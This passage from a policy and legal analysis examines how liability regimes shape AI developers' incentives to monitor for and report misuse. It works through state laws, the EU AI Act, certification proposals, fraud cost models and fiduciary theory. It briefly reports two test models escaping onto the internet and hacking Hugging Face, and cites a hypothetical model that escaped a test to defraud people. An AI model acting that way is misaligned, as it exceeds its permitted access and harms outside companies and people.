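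| Digital Services Act | Possibly, if the Commission has designated its service and it neglected systemic risks | Only if it is a host and learns of a threat to life or safety |
| AI Act | Yes, if it failed to mitigate the risk of such attacks | Without undue delay once it knows its model was involved |
| American negligence law | Yes, if reasonable care includes monitoring | No general duty |

The size of the penalties matters as much as what triggers them. In any of the three states, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Under the AI Act, the maximum for a developer with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million. That sum could pay for a lot of monitoring, but it is unclear how much monitoring the Commission will demand.

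In the United States, the pharmacies' negligence suits would worry the developer far more than the state fines. The New York and Illinois laws expressly give private citizens no right to sue over violations. California's law has no such clause, though it leaves fines to the attorney general, according to Wilson Sonsini. But none of the laws replaces ordinary negligence claims, and the pharmacies could use the developer's own framework as evidence of what a careful company does. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards already have this kind of legal force.

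### Protection in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse. They would still be liable for their own accidents, such as a model that escaped from a test and defrauded people.

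Dean Ball, a policy researcher, lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards such a system might cover. If a certifier required this monitoring, a developer would have to look for misuse to get the protection, and victims could no longer use the developer's flags to win damages. This most directly addresses the problem of flags becoming evidence.

Ball also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI development. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort litigation, compared with 85 per cent under the federal vaccine injury program. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts set few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar harms.

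But the vaccine program pays victims, whereas the pharmacies in the example would get nothing from a certified developer, and the attacker is unlikely to have $1.4 billion. Kierans and colleagues look instead to nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by outsiders. They think AI companies should likewise stay responsible for misuse. They also suggest that a cap on liability, like the one for American nuclear operators, could encourage developers to adopt rigorous standards. Under a cap, victims would still get some compensation, and developers would still have some reason to do more than a certifier requires.

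It is also hard to decide what a certified developer should owe when it knows about a plot. Suppose a reviewer had read the pharmacy plan and a manager had ignored her. Protecting the developer even then would give it much less reason to act on its flags. But if the protection excludes cases of actual knowledge, a certified developer is safest doing only the monitoring its certifier requires and finding as little as possible. The exclusion could work if certifiers tested how much misuse a developer's monitoring ought to find. That would take skill, and developers might prefer a certifier that didn't try, since certifiers would compete on cost and methods. Ball says his design includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom".

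California considered a weaker form of protection in SB 813. The bill came from Fathom, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model. The pharmacies could still have sued, but they would have had to rebut that presumption. Flags the developer had ignored would have been obvious evidence against it, so the presumption would have most helped a certified developer with few flags.

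Legislators dropped the presumption before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to use these auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court would probably have considered a good audit anyway.

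SB 813 does not require developers to monitor for misuse or report it, and it does not keep an audit's bad findings from plaintiffs. A developer considering a voluntary audit of its classifiers therefore faces much the same choice as factory owners did before states passed audit privilege laws.

### What developers asked for

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The month before, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although the law did not require it to. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its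 confidential information.

That would be a real duty to look, and notably, a developer asked for it. But it covers what models do during development, so it would not have required anyone to look for the pharmacy attacker.

Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 partly to address concerns from Anthropic. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and added the clause ruling out private suits, though the article doesn't identify who asked for those two changes.

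## Comparing the cases: which monitoring and reporting rules reward looking

Economists have asked since the early 1990s how liability affects what people choose to find out. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that liability can give people the right incentive to learn about the risks they create, while Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, showed that it can lead a company to stop monitoring. The effect depends mainly on whether learning about a harm makes the company more likely to pay for it.

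### Why finding out can cost more

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considers people who don't know how dangerous their activity is but can find out, which would help them choose the right precautions. Under strict liability they pay for all the harm they cause, so they gain from the information whenever society does. Under negligence they learn the right amount if courts require them to find out what they reasonably should, or judge their precautions as if they had. Under other versions of negligence they may learn too much or too little.

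Insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that someone who dislikes risk may prefer ignorance even when information is free. An insured company that hasn't investigated pays a premium based on the average danger. If it investigates, it may learn that its own activity is unusually dangerous and pay more for insurance and precautions. The information also helps it choose precautions, so whether it prefers to investigate depends on which effect is larger. The risk of higher costs probably matters more to a start-up than to a company that can easily absorb losses.

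In Shavell's basic argument, the company pays for the harm whether or not it investigated. But wrongdoing inside companies often stays hidden, and a company's own monitoring can expose it. Arlen built a theory around this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) and developed it further with Reinier Kraakman in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They explain that when a company is strictly liable, monitoring has two opposing effects on its expected penalty. Monitoring lowers the penalty by deterring some employees from breaking the law, but raises it by making the government more likely to discover the remaining offenses.

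In their example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor, and the government catches one in five. If the company monitors, only three break the law, but the government catches half of them. With a fine of F for each offense and a monitoring cost of M, the company expects to pay:

- without monitoring, 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring, 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M

Monitoring prevents two offenses and still costs the company more. Raising the fine makes the gap wider.

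Good records can be used against the company that keeps them. Arlen and Kraakman mention Princeton Newport, a trading firm that recorded its traders' phone calls. The government used the recordings as evidence against the firm.

Arlen and Kraakman's theory needs some adjustment for AI developers, because a company is normally liable for its employees' wrongs but not for its customers' crimes. Monitoring in their theory also works mainly by making employees afraid of getting caught, whereas a developer can stop a crime directly by closing the account.

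### One hundred frauds

Suppose an AI developer's customers will commit 100 frauds in a year if nobody stops them, and each will cost its victim $1 million. Monitoring costs the developer $5 million, flags 60 of the frauds, and prevents 40 of those. The other 60 frauds still happen: 20 that the developer flagged but failed to stop, and 40 that it never noticed. Monitoring is worthwhile for society because it costs $5 million and prevents $40 million in losses.

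If the developer is liable only for frauds it knew about, it pays $25 million if it looks ($5 million for monitoring and $20 million for the flagged frauds it failed to stop) and nothing if it doesn't.

Under a negligence rule that includes a duty to look, a developer that doesn't monitor pays $40 million for the 40 frauds that monitoring would have prevented. A developer that monitors carefully has met its duty and pays only the $5 million cost of monitoring, although 60 victims get nothing from the developer.

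Under strict liability, if every victim sued and won, looking would be cheaper for the developer than not looking ($65 million against $100 million), which is Shavell's result. But many victims will never find out which AI tool the fraudster used. If suits succeed for 20 per cent of unflagged frauds and 60 per cent of flagged ones, because a flag is good evidence, a developer that looks pays for 12 of the 20 flagged frauds and eight of the 40 unflagged ones, or $25 million including the cost of monitoring. A developer that doesn't look pays for 20 of the 100 frauds, or $20 million.

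If the law stopped flags from improving a victim's chances in court, suits would succeed for 20 per cent of all 60 remaining frauds. Looking would then cost $17 million ($5 million plus $12 million) and would again be cheaper than not looking.

The last column of the table shows the smallest number of flagged frauds the developer would have to prevent for looking to cost it less than not looking. The other assumptions stay the same.

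| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of ignorance | Prevented frauds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known frauds | $25 million | Nothing | No number is enough |
| Negligence with a duty to look | $5 million | $40 million | 6 |
| Strict liability, every victim wins | $65 million | $100 million | 6 |
| Strict liability, flags raise the odds | $25 million | $20 million | 49 |
| Strict liability, flags can't raise the odds | $17 million | $20 million | 26 |

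Society also gains once monitoring prevents six frauds, so negligence with a duty to look and full strict liability both align the developer's interest with society's. If flags raise the odds of liability, the developer has to stop 49 of the 60 frauds it flags before monitoring saves it money. A developer with enough reviewers might manage that, but one with a long backlog would not. Under a rule that covers only known frauds, a developer that stopped all 60 would still lose the $5 million it spent on monitoring, because it would not have been liable for frauds it didn't know about.

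Higher damages wouldn't help in the strict liability example where flags raise the odds. The developer loses 20 suits whether it looks or not, so looking always costs $5 million more. If damages rose to $10 million per fraud, looking would cost $205 million and not looking would cost $200 million.

The negligence figures rest on an optimistic view of courts. If a jury blames the developer for all 20 flagged frauds it failed to stop, however carefully it monitored, looking costs $25 million. Not looking then has a higher expected cost only if the developer thinks courts are more than 62.5 per cent likely to make it pay the $40 million for not looking. Courts have not settled whether AI developers must monitor their users, so its lawyers could easily put the chance lower.

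### Lower penalties for companies that look

The strict liability rule under which flags can't raise the odds of liability is close to a remedy Arlen and Kraakman discuss. The law can protect a company's findings with an audit privilege or use immunity. Use immunity lets the government use the findings against the individual wrongdoers but not against the company. It is clearly better for AI misuse, because a privilege could stop prosecutors from using a flag against the fraudster. But Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust use immunity, because they think it "strains credulity" that a company would report misconduct and expect the authorities to ignore what they had just learned.

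Another remedy is to divide the damages by the chance that a suit succeeds. In the fraud example, the developer would pay $5 million for each successful suit over an unflagged fraud and about $1.67 million for each one over a flagged fraud. Its expected cost would then be $1 million per fraud, and looking would cost it $35 million less than not looking. However, a judge would have to estimate how often victims of hidden frauds win, and some juries would find it strange to charge a company less for a crime it knew about.

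Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high default penalty, with a lower one for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Suppose the developer pays $2 million for each suit it loses, but only $1 million if it has met those duties. Looking still costs $25 million, but not looking now costs $40 million. Any default penalty above $1.25 million would make looking the less expensive choice. Unlike a pure negligence rule, this one still holds companies that monitor well partly liable, so they have a reason to prevent the remaining frauds. An article in ProMarket similarly argues that countries should not let an "ostensibly effective compliance program" exempt companies from liability.

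The federal guidelines for sentencing companies have had this structure since 1991, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the discounts were badly designed. A large company that reported a crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility might cut its fine only by half, so it would report only if it thought the government had at least an even chance of finding out anyway. The same problem affects any discount for AI developers, since outsiders can see very little of what happens on a developer's servers.

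### The cases side by side

The table compares the main legal regimes on what triggers liability or a duty, and on how they treat a company that looks.

| Regime | Trigger | Duty to look | Protection for finders | Duty to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libel law in the Prodigy case | Control over users' posts | No | None | Remove libels or answer for them | Punished moderation |
| Section 230 | None for users' posts | No | Very broad | None | Looking is safe, and so is ignoring complaints |
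| Copyright safe harbor | Knowledge of a particular upload | No | None for uploads it finds and leaves up | Remove the upload | Can reward waiting for notices |
| Contributory infringement after *Cox* | Intent | No | Not needed | None | Knowing is safe, but nothing rewards looking |
| Child abuse images | Actual knowledge | No | Immunity for reports | Report | Some companies scan heavily, others hardly at all |
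| Bank Secrecy Act | Inadequate monitoring, or reason to suspect | Yes | Immunity from customers' suits | Report | Banks look and over-report, unless they expect weak enforcement |
| Environmental audits | The violation itself | Only for some pollution | Lower penalties, or secrecy in some states | Disclose and correct, for lower federal penalties | More disclosure, mostly of minor violations |
| Aviation safety reports | The mistake itself | No | Penalty waiver | None | Many reports of mistakes people already knew about |
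| State AI laws | Discovery or reasonable belief | Only what the developer promises | None | Report rare, severe incidents | Rewards vague promises |
| EU AI Act | Serious risks from a model | In effect, yes | None specific to finders | Reduce risks and report incidents | Should reward looking, if the Commission enforces it |
| Negligence in the Tumbler Ridge suits | Undecided | Undecided | None | Undecided | The flag strengthens the families' case |

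These regimes differ in too many ways for the table to show what causes what. But protecting companies that find abuse does not seem to be enough by itself to make them look. Companies that report child abuse images have broad immunity, yet Apple still chose not to scan iCloud photos for them. The bank rules add a duty to look, but TD Bank left its monitoring largely unchanged for years, even though regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns.

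The environmental cases suggest that rules can also reward monitoring by making it more likely that someone else will find the problem. In the fraud example with strict liability, monitoring costs the developer less than not monitoring once more than about 28 per cent of suits over unflagged frauds succeed. A law could therefore encourage monitoring without mentioning it, by helping victims trace a scam message to the AI service that wrote it.

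### Setting a minimum and testing it

A legislature could require large developers to meet a minimum standard of monitoring, such as scanning every conversation on their own servers for a short list of serious crimes and catching at least 80 per cent of the test conversations an examiner sends. Such a standard does more than any other design here to remove the reward for ignorance, because not looking would itself break the law.

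The standard would not have to be perfect. Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a poorly drafted monitoring duty leads to some monitoring, whereas simple strict liability may lead to none. They add that courts can judge equipment such as video cameras more easily than human effort. Similarly, an examiner could confirm that a classifier ran on every conversation, but it would be much harder to tell whether a reviewer read the flags properly.

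The main objection to a minimum standard is surveillance, because scanning would become compulsory for everyone, including people who chose a service because it promised not to read their messages. If the law also required providers to send the results to the police, courts might treat the scanning as a government search. Limiting the scanning to a short list of crimes, with no general duty to report to the police, would reduce both problems. Criminals could still switch to open-weight models, which no standard for hosted services can cover.

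An outside auditor could check what developers leave unmonitored. The share of traffic that no classifier reads is the easiest thing to measure, and publishing that share would make it harder for a developer to reduce monitoring unnoticed. The equivalent figure for TD Bank was the 92 per cent of transactions that it failed to monitor.

Measuring what the classifiers miss is much harder. In the earlier hypothetical about planned violence, only about one unflagged conversation in a million involves a real plan, so an auditor would have to read about a million private conversations to expect to find one. Test conversations would protect users' privacy, but a developer could tune its classifier to recognize them, and it might then pass every audit while missing most real criminals. Auditors would have to write new tests often and keep them secret. Random sampling is more practical for common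 misuse such as fraud, where a few thousand conversations may be enough.

### Counting misuse without naming users

Developers can also study misuse across many conversations without having employees read them. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, uses Claude to summarize each conversation while leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, since an unusual topic could identify someone. Employees see the remaining groups and their sizes.

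If monitoring shows that 0.2 per cent of conversations involve impersonating a bank, the developer has general knowledge of fraud. That knowledge would help a negligence suit more than a claim that the developer aided a particular fraudster.

The developer gains specific knowledge if its staff trace a group back to accounts. Anthropic reported in 2024 that Clio had helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic identified and removed the accounts.

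Some cases are less clear. Suppose a group covers 200 accounts, and an employee reads summaries from 20 of them, chosen at random, with the names removed. Nineteen describe obvious fraud. The company now has strong reason to suspect almost every account in the group, though it can't identify any of them. If a manager forbids staff to look up the accounts, a prosecutor could argue that this is willful blindness under *Global-Tech*. That argument would be much weaker if the company had designed the system from the start so that nobody could trace a group back to its accounts.

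Such a system would also hide some dangerous people. A lone user planning a shooting may never appear in it, because the size limit that protects users' privacy removes unusual topics. So aggregate analysis can show a developer how common fraud is, but it can't replace classifiers that look for individual threats.

The law could give aggregate findings a limited privilege. Victims could still use the flag on a fraudster's account as evidence, but not a study showing that the developer's classifier missed 40 per cent of frauds. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, support part of the reasoning. In their model, companies learn more about the risks of their products when they may withhold bad results. Consumers lose some information, but the companies' extra learning can still leave society better off. Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 working paper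 reported that the same holds under negligence, while under strict liability it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure.

One of Arlen and Kraakman's main objections to environmental audit privileges is that they protect individual culprits. A privilege for aggregate findings would also avoid this objection, because a study that identifies no users contains little evidence against them.

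Companies might use the privilege to conceal what they know about their own products. Much of Meta's research on teenagers consisted of aggregate findings, and a broad privilege might have kept the states from comparing that research with the company's public denials. The privilege should therefore end when a company's public statements contradict its findings, and regulators should see the findings either way. Courts would also have to watch for companies that label an investigation of, for example, three suspicious accounts an "aggregate study" to get the privilege.

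### What happens after a flag

The law could protect developers from liability if they act reasonably on what they find. In the fraud example, if liability covers only known frauds, this protection would cut the cost of looking from $25 million to $5 million, but not looking would still cost nothing. Arlen and Kraakman criticize audit privileges for the same reason, arguing that they remove a reason not to monitor without giving companies a reason to do it. Protection works better if a developer can get it only by monitoring, as in Ball's certification proposal.

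The protection could also make developers too quick to close accounts. If closing an account always counts as reasonable, a cautious developer will close every flagged account. In the earlier hypothetical about the violence classifier, that would mean closing the accounts behind about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 90 people with real plans. The law would need to protect a developer that examined a flag, recorded a sensible reason for leaving the account open and turned out to be wrong.

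Developers could also report their own failures to a neutral body that cannot fine them, as pilots report theirs to NASA. A developer might describe a wording that got past its fraud classifier for two months, so that competitors could test their own classifiers against it. The report wouldn't need to name any users.

Arlen and Kraakman's analysis shows why the lack of punishment matters. A company that has discovered its own failure will report it only if

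penalty after reporting < chance that the government finds out anyway × penalty for staying silent.

If reporting costs $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the penalty for silence must exceed $10 million. A neutral body can make reporting nearly free, so the penalty doesn't have to be so large. But developers might then report every trivial error, especially if each report brought them immunity, and the body's staff could miss the serious ones. Takáts's proposed fee for each report would discourage trivial reports, though a fee high enough to work might discourage useful ones too. Threats to someone's life should go straight to the police, because a system for studying mistakes would be too slow.

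For those threats, written escalation rules could specify who reads a serious flag, how quickly, and who decides whether to call the police. OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge families disagree about who made that decision, and a clear rule would at least have settled who was supposed to make it. A deadline would also make it easier to see when a review was late, so a flag left unread over a weekend would be harder to excuse.

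This visibility gives companies a reason to write loose rules or to make difficult decisions by phone. A regulator could set minimum deadlines but could do little about the phone calls. The rules could also cause over-reporting if a reviewer has to justify leaving a threat unreported but can refer it to the police with one click. Requiring a short explanation for either decision would make the effort involved more equal.

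### Whether not knowing is itself a breach

The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that some developers already have a moral duty to look. Lange compares them to fiduciaries, such as trustees, who make decisions on behalf of people who depend on them. A user may return to a chatbot for months, reveal private problems and come to rely on it. The developer controls how the chatbot behaves and can see patterns across users that no single user can. Lange thinks the developer has invited this reliance by designing the chatbot to seem attentive and concerned, even if its terms of service deny any special obligation.

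A fiduciary's duty of care includes a duty to investigate. If a chatbot is slowly reinforcing users' delusions and the developer could detect this but doesn't, Lange holds that "the not-knowing is itself the violation". The developer is in breach even if it could not have prevented the harm. This reverses the incentive developers have when liability depends on what they know.

The argument is most convincing for harm to the user. If Google owed Jonathan Gavalas a duty to investigate, it could not defend itself by saying that nobody had read the 38 flags his father alleges. But Lange makes an ethical case for changes inside companies and does not propose a new kind of lawsuit. Whether AI developers are fiduciaries is also open to dispute. Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that the platforms' business interests conflict with their users' interests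 and that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange tries to meet these objections by limiting the argument to long-term use of AI assistants.

The argument offers much less support for protecting victims of misuse, because a fiduciary owes these duties to the user. In a fraud case, the user is the fraudster, and the retired teacher he cheats may never have used the chatbot. A strong duty of loyalty to users could make a developer slower to report them. Lange allows developers to change their systems to prevent abuse and protect third parties, but that permission is weaker than a duty to find out who threatens them. The duties to protect users and third parties overlap when a user's illness makes him dangerous. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, monitoring the man's conversations for his own sake might also have protected the woman who says he stalked her.

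Even a duty to investigate has limits, since no developer can look for everything. Lange would require only reasonable monitoring but would not let the developer alone decide what is reasonable. Outside reviewers with no commercial ties to the company would examine its monitoring systems and cost estimates, and could publish what they found. A developer that called monitoring too expensive but refused this review would not meet the standard. Such reviews would usefully supplement the audits Illinois will require, which mainly check whether a developer keeps its own promises.

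Lange also addresses developers that design a system so that they can't see harm and then say they did it for privacy. Protecting privacy can legitimately limit the duty to investigate, but a developer breaches that duty if it chooses a design to keep itself ignorant. Because the distinction depends on the developer's reasons, Lange would have developers document them. Those records would expose a company whose engineers wrote that encryption would make the fraud reports stop. They would be much less useful against a company that wanted both privacy and ignorance but wrote down only the privacy reason.
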